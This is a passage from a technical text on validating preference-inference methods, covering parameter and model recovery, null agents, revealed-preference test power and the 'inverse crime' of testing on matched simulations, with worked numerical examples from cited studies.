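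The influence of a strong prior also fades as data accumulate, but sometimes slowly. Suppose a Bayesian method assumes that weights centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the agent's true weight is 1. If the agent's choices occur in exactly the expected proportions, the posterior peaks at 0.19 after 100 choices, 0.68 after 1,000 and 0.95 after 10,000. A quicker check is to move the centre of the prior and refit the same data. If the estimate moves almost as far as the prior did, the behaviour is contributing little to the estimate.

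To tell a bug from non-identifiability, the tester can fix the doubtful parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the best likelihood against the fixed value. A flat curve means the data cannot determine the parameter. If the choice probabilities are exact, a sharp peak far from the true value suggests a bug. The tester can then look for the bug by calculating the choice probabilities a second way. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026), for instance, derives formulas for its agents' choice probabilities and checks them against simulations.

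### A learning rate that stops mattering

Despite this check, the study by Ostwald and colleagues found a parameter that its method could not recover. The task has two buttons. One pays with some probability, and the other pays with one minus that probability. The simulated agent estimates how likely the right button is to pay. Each trial's outcome counts as 1 if it favours the right button (the right one paid or the left one did not) and as 0 otherwise. The agent then updates its estimate by the learning-rate rule from the previous section, which can be rewritten as:

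new estimate = (1 − learning rate) × old estimate + learning rate × outcome

The agent decides on the right-hand button if the estimate is above 0.5 and on the left-hand one otherwise. A noise parameter gives the probability that it presses the other button by mistake.

Ostwald and colleagues tested nine learning rates, from 0.1 to 0.9, at each of nine noise levels. For each of the 81 combinations, they simulated 60 datasets with ten blocks of 30 trials, the same amount of data as in their experiment with people. Learning rates from 0.1 to 0.3 recovered adequately when the noise was below 0.4. Above 0.5, the average estimate barely changed with the true learning rate and depended mostly on the noise. The noise parameter recovered well.

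The update rule explains this. With a learning rate of 0.6, the new estimate is at least 0.6 after an outcome of 1 and at most 0.4 after an outcome of 0, whatever the old estimate was. The agent therefore always repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that did not. Agents with any learning rate above 0.5 behave the same way, so the likelihood is flat in that range. Recovery would not improve with exact choice probabilities, ten times the data, a known noise level, or new environments that changed only the buttons' chances of paying.

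Payouts between 0 and 1 could help. If the old estimate is 0.9 and the outcome is 0.4, an agent with a learning rate of 0.6 would lower its estimate to 0.60 and choose the right button, while an agent with a learning rate of 0.9 would lower it to 0.45 and choose the left.

This limit affects how the real data can be interpreted. A model with no learning rate fitted 44 of the 60 participants best. The other 16 had estimated learning rates between 0.10 and 0.67, most of them low, with a smaller cluster of high values. An estimate above 0.5 supports the conclusion that a person mostly followed the last outcome, but a difference between estimates of 0.55 and 0.65 is not evidence that two people learn at different speeds.

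### Trade-offs in prospect theory

More often, the data determine a combination of parameters but not each one separately. In the earlier study of cyclists, only 10 of the 100 pairs of routes separated length from steepness, and the weight for length had a standard error of 0.63. The standard error falls to 0.20 if the tester fixes the weight for steepness at its true value, so most of the error came from the trade-off between the two weights.

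Researchers have studied such trade-offs closely in cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, use a simplified version for gambles that pay x dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. The value of such a gamble is

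V = exp(−(−log p)^γ) · x^α

The agent chooses between two gambles using the Boltzmann rule with choice precision β. The curvature α controls how quickly the value of money levels off as the amount grows, and γ controls how much the agent distorts probabilities.

Sloman and colleagues began with the easiest case, fixing γ and β at 0.5 and estimating only α. They simulated 300 people, 100 each with an α of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all choosing between the same 200 randomly selected pairs of gambles. The estimates clustered tightly around the true value when α was 0.8 but varied much more when it was 0.2. Since γ and β were fixed at their true values, a trade-off between parameters could not have caused this extra variation.

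Recovery failed because changes in α barely affect choices when α is small. For example, when an agent chooses between a 37% chance of $10 and a 45% chance of $2, raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the probability of choosing the $10 gamble from 51.4% to 52.9%. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 69.2% to 74.7%, nearly four times as much. When Sloman and colleagues also estimated γ, their estimates of it were more precise at an α of 0.8 than at 0.5, especially for low values of γ.

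If β is estimated too, a change in β can offset a change in α, because α changes the scale of the values as well as their curvature. In the example, the two gambles differ in value by 1.62 when α is 0.8 and by 2.17 when it is 0.9. An agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 therefore makes this choice with the same probabilities as one with α = 0.9 and β = 0.37. Choices with other payouts can tell the two agents apart, but only if the payouts vary enough.

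In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2021) found strong dependence between the value parameters and the choice-rule parameters in prospect theory and in models of categorisation and memory. They argue that this dependence is especially likely when a model combines a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule, as most methods for inferring preferences do. In their simulations, the dependence made it harder to detect differences between groups and associations between a parameter and other measurements.

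Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, has a similar problem. Prospect theory represents it with a parameter that multiplies the value of every loss. But *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2011) shows that the model can produce loss aversion without this parameter unless the researcher constrains the others. For example, if the curvature parameter α is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a loss of $100 weighs 1.58 times as much as a gain of $100, even with a loss-aversion parameter of 1. An α of 0.8 for both and a loss-aversion parameter of 1.58 would give the same ratio. At $10, the ratio falls to 1.26 in the first case but stays at 1.58 in the second. If all the payouts in an experiment are close to $100, however, a method cannot determine which parameter is responsible.

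### Remedies

Changing the task is often more efficient than collecting more data. If the cyclists' study used 50 pairs of each kind instead of 90 and 10, the standard errors would fall from 0.63 to 0.28 for length and from 0.67 to 0.40 for steepness, with no extra choices. Reducing the error for length that far with the original mix would take five times as many pairs.

A design that improves estimates for some agents can make them worse for others. Sloman and colleagues selected the 200 pairs of gambles whose choice probabilities changed most for values of α between 0.1 and 0.3. Estimates became more precise for simulated people with an α of 0.2 and especially 0.5, but slightly less precise for those with an α of 0.8. An earlier measure by Broomell and Bhatia (2014) rates how well a set of gambles distinguishes parameter values, but it does not account for such differences between ranges.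 Testers should therefore check a new design across the whole range of plausible values.

Reparameterising means writing the same model with different parameters. In prospect theory, the tester could divide every payout by $10 before applying α, so that $10 always has a value of 1. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 then changes the difference in value between the two example gambles only from 0.26 to 0.27, so β hardly has to change to compensate. This makes the search easier and the estimate of β, in the new units, more precise. But reparameterising adds no information, so with maximum likelihood the estimate of α is no more accurate.

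Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues suggest changing the noise instead, for example by assuming that people choose the worse option at a constant rate. The scale of the values then no longer affects choices, which removes its trade-off with β. However, this is a different claim about behaviour, and it can make other parameters harder to recover. In the bandit study, all learning rates above 0.5 looked alike because, with a constant error rate, the choices contained no trace of how strongly the agent favoured a button. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues also found, in two real datasets on risky choice, that changing the noise could change the conclusions about the estimated parameters. Researchers should therefore choose a noise model because it describes people well, and not only because its parameters are easy to recover.

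Fixing a parameter at an assumed value also removes a trade-off, but any error in that value biases the other estimates. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) notes that many models are identifiable only if the researcher fixes their scale in this way. In the canteen example, assuming a β of 1 instead of 2 doubled the estimated gap. If a researcher fixes the same β for everyone, people who choose more consistently will therefore seem to have stronger preferences.

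A hierarchical prior estimates the average and spread of a parameter in a group and uses them to improve each person's estimate. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports significantly more reliable estimates of individual risk preferences than other common methods gave. The drawback is *shrinkage*, the pull towards the group average described earlier.

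With trade-offs, shrinkage can also transfer part of one preference to another. Suppose that the cyclists' true weights are independent, with an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and that the method has learned this correctly. With the original 100 pairs, the typical error for length halves, from 0.63 to 0.32. But a cyclist whose true weights are 0.5 for length and 0 for steepness will receive estimates that average 0.30 and 0.17. This happens because moderate values of both weights are more probable under the prior than a large value of one, and the data only weakly distinguish between these possibilities. Where the likelihood is completely flat, as for learning rates above 0.5, the prior alone determines how the posterior is distributed within that range.

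Other kinds of data may add information that choices lack. Hübner and Pelzer explain that different parameter values are more likely to produce the same result if the researcher keeps only the average response time instead of the whole distribution. In preference studies, response times could help when an agent always picks the same option, because its choices then set no upper limit on the utility gap between the options. If agents decide faster when the gap is larger, the researcher can estimate its size from their speed. But the model then needs extra parameters, such as how much evidence the agent requires before it responds, and the tester has to check that the method can recover those too.

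Extra data do not always help as much as theory suggests. Helzner's 25 gambles with known odds, for example, hardly narrowed the intervals for the utilities. If the trade-off remains, the researcher can report only what the data determine. For the cyclists, this is the sum of the two weights, and for participants with high estimated learning rates, it is that their rates are above 0.5.

### What a failed test rules out

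If a parameter fails a recovery test, researchers should not interpret estimates of it from that task and method. The failure may affect only part of the parameter's range, as it did for the learning rates. It may also disappear with a different estimator, as it did for the models that Hübner and Pelzer re-examined.

A model can fail a recovery test and still predict behaviour well. With any learning rate above 0.5, the model predicts the same button presses, so a wrong estimate in that range does not change its predictions in the original task. The model in the cyclists' study predicts choices well when one route is both longer and steeper, because those choices depend on the well-measured sum. It predicts less well when the routes differ only in length.

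The agent may also still have the preference, as the scenery-loving cyclists did when all the routes they were offered were equally scenic. For the same reason, finding no difference between two groups on a poorly recovered parameter is only weak evidence that the groups are alike.

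## Checking for preferences that are not there

The tests so far simulate agents that have a preference and check whether the method measures it correctly. A method can do well on such agents and still find the preference in agents that lack it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much the weather changes the canteen woman's taste for hot meals. The researcher estimates her utility gap from 50 rainy days and again from 50 dry days, then takes the absolute difference. If people's true differences average 1 with a spread of 0.5, the true and measured differences correlate at close to 0.9. But if the woman's true gap is 0.5 whatever the weather, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so the two differ by 0.18 on average. Absolute differences can't be negative, so averaging them over many such people would not bring the result down to zero.

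Testers can detect false reports of a preference by running the whole pipeline on many *null agents*, which lack that preference, so the correct estimate is zero. They record the average estimate and how often the method reports a preference. If the method reports one whenever its 95% interval excludes zero, it should do so for about 5% of null agents. If it reports no preference in any of 60 null agents, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 5%.

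### Random, habitual and matched agents

The simplest null agent chooses at random. Wilson and Collins include one among their five models of the slot machine task because some participants press buttons without engaging with the task. Their random agent can also favour one button, and a method can mistake this kind of bias for a preference. Suppose the hot meal is always on the left and a diner with no preference between the lunches goes left 60% of the time. With β fixed at 2, the method returns a gap of 0.20 in favour of the hot meal, and more data will not correct it. To prevent this error, the researcher can swap the sides at random or add a side-bias term to the model. When Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a side bias, adding such a term greatly improved recovery of both the learning rate and the choice precision.

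An agent driven by habit is a harder test, because its behaviour resembles a preference. Wilson and Collins simulate one that favours options it has recently chosen often, regardless of reward. A simpler version repeats yesterday's lunch with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Over many years it eats both lunches equally often, but in any 100 days it may eat the same one for weeks. The number of hot lunches therefore varies about three times as much as for a random chooser. A method that treats the lunches as independent will report a significant preference for one lunch in about half of these agents. Including a term for repetition in the behavioural model corrects this, as Danwitz and colleagues did for their slot machine players.

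A matched null agent is a simulated copy of a real participant without the trait being tested. It faces the same situations, makes the same number of choices and has the participant's fitted values for all other parameters. To test the effect of weather, the tester would simulate the woman's choices over her actual sequence of rainy and dry days, using the same utility gap for both. Repeating this 200 times shows what differences the method finds when weather has no effect on her. If 30 of the 200 copies show a difference at least as large as hers, her difference is weak evidence that weather matters.

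### Planning depth that does not depend on the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* uses matched null agents to check whether people look further ahead in some situations than in others. In one task, 52 people had 30 seconds to guide a pedestrian through traffic. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and scored more at higher speeds. For each person, the method learned one reward function and four policies, which differ in how many steps of reward they add up explicitly (2, 3, 5 or 10 in the pedestrian task). A router then estimated how likely the person was to use each policy in each state.

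The researchers summarised each router with two measures. The *depth shift* is the average planning depth in dangerous states minus the average in safe states. *Depth variability* measures how much the mixture of depths depends on the state. It is the entropy of the person's overall mixture minus the average entropy of the mixtures in individual states. For example, someone who always uses depth 2 in half of the states and depth 10 in the other half has a variability of log 2, or 0.69. Someone who picks between those depths at random in every state has a variability of 0.

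More anxious participants had lower depth variability. The rank correlation was −0.295 (p = 0.033), and it weakened to −0.225 (p = 0.108) when the researchers controlled for task score.

To test the measures, the researchers built a synthetic agent from each person's four policies and fitted router. The agent replayed the person's maps or traffic scenarios in the same order. At every step, it drew a depth from the router and then an action from the policy for that depth. The researchers fitted a new router to this behaviour, keeping the policies fixed, and compared the measures from the new router with those from the original.

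They then removed the trait in three ways. "Own-mixture" agents use the person's average mixture of depths in every state, so their true depth shift and variability are zero, but overall they favour the same depths as the person. "Group-mixture" agents all use the group's average mixture, and "swapped-mixture" agents use the average mixture of another participant. The researchers ran the group-mixture and swapped-mixture agents only on the highway. The results for the other agents were:

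| Measure | Task | Rank correlation, original and recovered | Median with the fitted routers | Median for own-mixture agents (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of depth shift | Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Size of depth shift | Highway | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Depth variability | Pedestrian | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Depth variability | Highway | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

In the pedestrian task, estimated depth variability was more than half its typical size even when there was none. The estimated depth shift was more accurate, but it was still a quarter of its typical size in agents whose depth never shifts. A researcher who saw only its rank correlation of 0.90 would not expect an error that large.

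A likely reason is that a flexible router fits chance differences between states, and because depth variability cannot be negative, these differences raise its average instead of cancelling out. Longer fitting seems to make this worse. Among the real pedestrians, average variability rose from 0.31 after 250 fitting steps to 0.48 after 500 and 1.13 after 10,000, while predictions of held-out choices got worse. The correlation with anxiety strengthened from −0.13 to −0.295 and then −0.34. The researchers chose 500 steps because, among the lengths that predicted choices acceptably, it gave the best agreement between training runs. But training runs could also agree because the same bias affects the same people in each one.

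The results from the null agents suggest such a bias. The variability recovered from own-mixture agents had a correlation of −0.24 with the real participants' anxiety scores, compared with −0.17 for the agents that used the fitted routers. The researchers conclude that a correlation of this size can arise from people's overall mixtures alone. Variability can't exceed the entropy of the overall mixture, so the method can recover little of it, real or false, from someone who nearly always uses one depth. Anxious people may therefore favour a narrower range of depths without adapting less to the situation.

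The depth shift result was more robust on the highway, where a larger shift was correlated with more motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking. With task scores controlled, the correlation was 0.42 in the real data and 0.28 for agents with the fitted routers. It was between −0.19 and 0.11 for all three kinds of null agent, so people's overall mixtures do not explain the correlation in the real data. The result was less clear in the pedestrian task, where the correlation was −0.175 in the real data, −0.23 for agents with the fitted routers and −0.13 for own-mixture agents.

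The test covers only the router, and its agents use the model's own policies. The researchers also warn that choice noise can look like a shift in planning depth. Someone who always plans equally far ahead but presses keys more erratically near cars might appear to change depth. None of the null agents behaves like this, so the tester would need to add one that does. To separate the two explanations, the researchers suggest running the full pipeline on independently generated agents.

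### Model recovery

Another way to ask whether a trait is present is to compare a model that includes it with one that doesn't. The larger model fits at least as well, because it can set the extra parameter to zero, so researchers penalise it for its size. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = k · log(n) − 2 · log(L)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k log(n) − 2 log(L), where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the likelihood at the best fit. With 100 choices, an extra parameter lowers the BIC, and so is favoured, only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.3. If the agent lacks the trait that the parameter represents, this happens by chance in about 3% of datasets. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of log(n), which raises the rate to about 16%.

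These rates assume ideal conditions, so the tester should measure them. *Model recovery* means simulating agents from every candidate model, fitting all the models to each agent, and counting which one wins. The result is a *confusion matrix*. For example:

| | Model A wins | Model B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents that follow A | 90 | 10 |
| 100 agents that follow B | 40 | 60 |

A researcher with real data knows which model won the comparison but not which model is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the winner is the true model. Suppose A wins 90% of the time when A is true and 40% of the time when B is true. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, a win for A gives a probability of 90/(90 + 40), or 69%, that A is true, and a win for B gives 60/(60 + 10), or 86%, that B is true. A win for B is therefore better evidence, even though the comparison recovers A more often. These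 probabilities also depend on the starting odds. If only one agent in five follows A, the probability that A is true after it wins is just 36%.

Wilson and Collins call the converted table an inversion matrix. In their slot machine task, the BIC selected the random model for every random agent. It selected their most complex model, which combines learning from payoffs with habit, for only 30% of the agents that followed it. But if all the models were equally likely at the start, the complex model was 97% likely to be true when selected, and the random model only 54%. The BIC must therefore also have selected the random model for about a fifth of the agents that followed the other four models. Agents that learn from payoffs but choose very imprecisely look random, and the BIC then selects the simplest model. When Wilson and Collins raised the minimum choice precision, the models became much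 easier to tell apart. So if the real agents choose imprecisely, the selection of the model without the trait is only weak evidence that they lack it.

### Risk aversion without a curved utility

A method can also find a preference when something other than utility produced the behaviour. *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* (Rosenbaum, Grassie and colleagues, 2022) studied 62 people aged 8 to 27 who learned by trial and error what several machines paid. One machine always paid 20 points, and another paid 0 or 40 with equal probability. When the average payoffs were equal, participants chose the risky machine only 37% of the time.

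The usual economic explanation is a curved utility, in which a payoff of r points is worth r^ρ with ρ below 1. Another is that people learn more from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. Take an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 for better-than-expected payoffs and 0.3 for worse ones. Its estimate Q of the risky machine settles around the point where the two pulls balance:

0.1 · (40 − Q) = 0.3 · Q

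The solution is 10 points, half the machine's average payoff, even though the agent's utility is linear. An agent with ρ = 0.5 and a single learning rate also values the risky machine the same as a guaranteed 10 points, because half of √40 equals √10.

Rosenbaum and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents from each model. True and recovered values correlated at 0.88 for ρ and at 0.79 and 0.88 for the two learning rates, so parameter recovery gives no reason to distrust either model, but model recovery does. A direct comparison selected the curved-utility model for 76% of the agents simulated from it, but also for 35% of the agents with two learning rates. If both models are equally likely beforehand, an agent for whom the curved-utility model is selected therefore has a 68% chance of having curved utility. Among the real participants, the two models nearly tied, with a median BIC of 131.1 for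 curved utility and 131.9 for two learning rates.

Rosenbaum and colleagues preferred the learning explanation, partly because simulations from it matched people's choices slightly better, but said that the question needs more research. A machine that paid 20 or 40 points with equal probability could help distinguish the two explanations, because the agent with two learning rates would value it at 25 points and the agent with curved utility at about 29.

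The model comparison rarely found a learning bias that was absent. It chose the one-rate model over the two-rate model for 98% of the agents simulated with one learning rate. However, it often missed a bias that was present, choosing the two-rate model for only 57% of the agents simulated with two rates. These misses occurred mainly when the two rates were similar.

### Choosing among 526 utility functions

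*Inferring Hidden Motives* applies model recovery to a much larger set of candidates. In its main experiment, 73 people chose between ways of dividing points with another player and predicted other people's choices. The researchers built 526 utility functions by switching 17 features on or off, such as concern for the other player's payoff and separate weights for envy and guilt. They fitted each function separately to every participant, added up the results, and ranked the functions by BIC. The top-ranked function has seven parameters: weights for one's own payoff, the other player's payoff, envy and guilt, and three exponents.

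To check this procedure, the researchers simulated 73 agents with parameter values based on the fits to real people. They ran the whole comparison with 4, 28, 52, 76, 100 or 124 games per agent. According to the main text, the true function ranked first in every simulation with more than 76 games. A chart caption gives the threshold as 16 games, which is not one of the numbers tested. The real participants played about 120 games, which is above both thresholds.

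Many of the 526 functions are near-duplicates, so the researchers also measured how far the winning function was from the true one. They compared the two functions' choice probabilities across all 625 possible games and counted the features on which the functions differed. Even with four games per agent, the winning function matched the true one on every feature the count could compare.

However, the simulations mostly used the top-ranked function to generate the data. This fills in one row of the confusion matrix, and a researcher needs the other rows to judge how strongly a win supports a function. The missing rows matter here because the researchers fitted each parameter separately to 73 people but counted it only once in the BIC. An extra parameter therefore adds a penalty of only about 9 points, while a useless one would improve the fit by about 73 points by chance, so the comparison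 may favour functions that include motives people don't have. Simulating agents from the seven-parameter function can't expose this problem, because a bias towards larger functions helps when a large function is true. A better test would simulate agents with no altruism, or with no separate weights for envy and guilt, and count how often a function with the absent motive wins.

In the real data, at least some of the complexity seems genuine. The best six-parameter function is the winning function with the weight on one's own payoff fixed at 1. Freeing that weight improved the fit by 144 points, about twice the improvement expected by chance.

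The function that best fits a group may not best fit each member. When the researchers allowed two functions instead of one, 37 of the 73 participants were better described by the second, which treats payoffs as gains and losses relative to a reference point of 3. The recovery test pooled all the agents, so it does not show how reliably the comparison can classify individuals. The comparison also ranks only the models included in it, as Wilson and Collins point out.

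### Would random choices pass?

Economists ask the more basic question of whether someone's choices are consistent with any utility function at all. Suppose a student has 12 tokens a week for coffee and cake. In the first week a coffee costs 1 token and a cake costs 2, and in the second week the prices swap. She spends all 12 tokens on 2 coffees and 5 cakes in the first week, and all 12 on 5 coffees and 2 cakes in the second. But each week she could have bought the other week's basket for 9 tokens and had 3 left for more coffee or cake. No utility function that always increases with more coffee or cake can explain both choices.

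The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that arise through longer chains of choices. If a person's purchases satisfy it, some well-behaved utility function explains them all. But a person may pass only because the test was hard to fail. The relevant null agent is someone who chooses at random, and the *power* of the test is the probability that such a person fails.

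Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring how often random choices pass the test by simulating consumers who spread their spending at random over everything they can afford, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker. In the example, a random student contradicts herself only if she spends less than a third of her tokens on coffee when coffee is cheap and less than a third on cake when cake is cheap. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, so 89% of random students pass. If a student is initially equally likely to be consistent or random, a pass raises the probability that she is consistent only from 50% to 53%. If the experiment used enough budgets that only 5% of random students passed, a pass would raise it to 95%.

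The test's power depends on whether the budgets cross. If the student's allowance doubled but prices stayed the same, she could not contradict herself whatever she bought. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note that tests on annual spending can be weak because incomes grow while relative prices change little. Researchers often allow small contradictions, which also weakens the test. If the student may waste up to 10% of her tokens, the share of students choosing at random who fail drops from 11% to 7%.

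*A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) gives simple formulas for the minimum power against random behaviour. But several economists have criticised purely random spending as too naive an alternative, and Andreoni and colleagues add that it ignores which baskets people actually choose. For example, a student who loves coffee might buy 10 coffees and 1 cake when coffee is cheap. That basket would cost 21 tokens in the other week, so moderate mistakes could not make her choices contradict each other. One remedy they discuss is to draw the simulated choices from those that other participants made with the same budget.

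Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, makes only part of each person's spending random. The simulated share of spending on each good is

(1 − λ) × observed share + λ × random share

where λ runs from 0, the person's real choices, to 1, Bronars' random consumer. The coffee lover spends 83% of her tokens on coffee in the first week. With λ = 0.25, her simulated share can't fall below 62%, so the power is zero. It stays at zero until λ exceeds 0.6. This is a matched null agent in the earlier sense, since it keeps as much of the person's behaviour as the researcher chooses. Hjertstrand applied the method to two experiments on altruism and found that for many participants the power depended strongly on λ. In one of them, an experiment by Andreoni and Miller, 13 of 142 people violated GARP over eight decisions, as did 5 of 34 over eleven.

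In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly and accepting approximate utility maximisation only if the data reject that assumption. Consumers therefore no longer pass easily just because the budgets they faced were unlikely to reveal violations of utility maximisation.

Even a powerful test of consistency misses one kind of null agent. A student who always spends half her tokens on coffee and half on cake, out of habit and without looking at the prices, will never violate GARP, because a utility function that weights the two goods equally predicts the same purchases.

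## What a pass shows when the simulator and the inference share a model

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers someone a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, and a method infers from the choices how much the person values each reward. The method assumes that people don't mind waiting. If this person does mind, the method will underestimate how much they value the later reward. A matched test cannot reveal this error, because its agents are simulated under the same assumption and don't mind waiting.

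### The inverse crime

The same problem arises wherever researchers infer hidden structure from indirect measurements, such as the inside of a body from X-rays or layers of rock from echoes. In a 1992 book on scattered waves, Colton and Kress coined the term *inverse crime* for testing a method on data generated with the method's own model. They warned that this makes the inversion trivial, and wrote that the simulator should have "no connection to the inverse solver", the program that works backwards from the data.

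Wirgin (2004) disputed this verdict in *The inverse crime*. In one of his examples, a physicist infers the position of a flat mirror from a reflected wave. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the reflection unchanged, so infinitely many positions fit one measurement, even with a perfect model. A matched test exposes this ambiguity, and the remedy, measuring at a second frequency, also follows from the model. Similarly, a matched test showed that the two-button task could not distinguish learning rates above 0.5.

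Wirgin's other argument is less convincing. Suppose a measurement equals x + 0.5x², where x is a hidden quantity, but the method assumes that it equals x. If x is 0.8, the method returns 1.12, which is 40% too high. Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not use a method unconnected to the process that made the data. That is good advice for choosing a model, but researchers cannot choose the process behind real data. If that process includes the squared term and their method omits it, they will make the same 40% error, and only a mismatched test can reveal it.

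Imaging researchers usually avoid the inverse crime by simulating in more detail than the method assumes. *Development of a Solvability Map*, for example, simulates objects of 384 × 384 pixels, combines neighbouring measurements, adds noise, and reconstructs an image of only 128 × 128 pixels.

For the same problem in geophysics, *Toward Realistic Modelling, Imaging and Inversion Testing* (Trad and Sanchez, 2023) recommends including more physics in the simulator than in the inversion. It points out that adding random noise to the data, a common response, does not solve the problem. Noise does not solve it in preference inference either, because a Boltzmann agent with a lower β is noisier but still follows the Boltzmann rule.

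Trad and Sanchez also compared matched and unmatched data from an artificial landscape with six small reservoirs between and beneath layers of salt. They first used echoes that another group had simulated with algorithms unknown to them, and the image seemed fine. With echoes from their own simulator, the same imaging program showed every reservoir with perfect clarity. They then switched to a different simulation algorithm and added repeated reflections from the surface, which the imaging program did not model. Noise appeared under the salt, and the image quality fell to about halfway between that of the first two. They think the repeated reflections mattered most, so this one omission from the imaging program may explain much of the difference.

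Real data can also be matched to a method by accident. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (*Implicit data crimes*, 2022) studied programs that reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete measurements. Raw measurements are scarce, so researchers often recreate them from finished images in public databases. But scanners and storage software have already processed those images in ways that make reconstruction easier, which made the programs look up to 48% better than they were. Something similar could happen with real choices if a researcher removed the participants whom a model fits badly and then tested the model's predictions on the rest.

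### What the simulator and the method can share

In preference inference, the simulator and the method can share any of the following:

| Shared part | How a real agent may differ | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice rule | It repeats earlier choices out of habit | The method mistakes habit for preference |
| Planner | It looks only two steps ahead | Distant rewards seem worthless to it |
| Discount | It discounts the future more steeply | Delayed rewards seem less valuable to it |
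| Features | It likes shade, which the study did not record | The method credits trees, hills or whatever else comes with shade |
| Transition model | It has false beliefs about what its actions do | The method mistakes false beliefs for preferences |
| Prior | It has an unusually strong preference | The estimate is too close to the average |
| Code | It does not share a mistake in the program | The mistake cancels in the test but not in the real study |

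The case in the last row limits how well a matched test can find bugs. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.5 per step, so it values a reward of 2 that is two steps away at 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The programmer includes this discount but miscounts the delay as one step. If the simulator and the method call the same faulty function, both value the delayed reward at 1, and the test correctly recovers 2. A real agent will behave as if the delayed reward were worth 0.5, but the method will undo only one step of discounting and return 1, half the true value. Such mistakes are easier to find if the simulator is written separately from the inference code, preferably by a different programmer.

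### Why more data does not help

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the parameters whose predictions are closest to the agent's true choice probabilities. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the agent chooses option a with probability q(a) and the model predicts p(a), the divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ_a q(a) · log(q(a) / p(a))

It is zero if the predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. To see why maximum likelihood minimises it, write the average log-likelihood per choice in a very long record as

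Σ_a q(a) · log p(a) = Σ_a q(a) · log q(a) − D(q‖p)

The first term on the right depends only on the agent. Parameters can therefore raise the likelihood only by lowering the divergence.

*Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) explains that the estimate converges to the true value if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the estimate usually still converges, but to the *pseudo-true* value, which makes the model diverge least from the process that generated the data. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this value as the actual target of the fitting procedure. Bayesian methods have the same target, since the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the pseudo-true value may not be meaningful.

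In a matched test, the true utility predicts the agent's choices exactly, so the smallest possible divergence is zero. If the utility is identifiable, the estimate then converges to it. The course notes *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* make the same point about imaging. They divide measurement error into noise and *model discrepancy*, the part caused by mistakes in the model. Simulating the data with the method's own model sets the model discrepancy to zero.

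### An agent that discounts

To put numbers on the opening example, suppose an agent values a prompt reward at 1 and another reward, which arrives two steps later, at 2. It discounts by 0.5 per step, so the later reward is worth 0.5 to it at the time of choice. With β = 1, it picks the later reward with probability

exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(1)) = 0.38

The method assumes the correct β and fixes the value of the prompt reward at 1, but it also assumes that the agent does not discount. It therefore looks for the value V at which an undiscounted agent would choose the later reward 38% of the time:

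V = 1 + log(0.38 / 0.62) ≈ 0.5

After 10,000 choices, the standard error is about 0.02, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.54. The true value of 2 is more than 70 standard errors above the estimate. More data would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

The method would have passed the matched test. If a tester simulates agents that don't discount, with values for the later reward from 0 to 3 and 10,000 choices each, the typical error in the recovered values is 0.02 to 0.03, and their correlation with the true values exceeds 0.999. The intervals have the right coverage, and a Bayesian version would pass simulation-based calibration.

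The problem does not show up in the fit to the real choices either. The method has one free parameter to match one choice probability, so its predictions are exactly right and the divergence is zero. A perfect fit shows that some utility in the model can produce the observed behaviour, but the agent may not have that utility.

Whether the error matters depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate of 0.5 is fine for predicting more choices of the same kind. But if both rewards become available immediately, an assistant relying on the estimate would give the agent the reward it values at 1 instead of the one it values at 2.

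### What a matched test is good for

Matched tests are still useful. Trad and Sanchez consider simulated data with a known answer essential for finding subtle programming errors, and some imaging researchers commit the inverse crime deliberately for this purpose. *A Simple but Universal Fully Linearized ADMM Algorithm*, which introduces an image reconstruction method, uses it to check that the program is correct. With complete and exact data, a correct program should return the original image, apart from tiny rounding errors. The earlier check with exact choice probabilities serves the same purpose in preference inference.

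A matched test also shows whether a study will have enough data. If 100 choices cannot determine an agent's utility when the model is correct, researchers have no reason to expect a precise estimate when it is only approximately correct.

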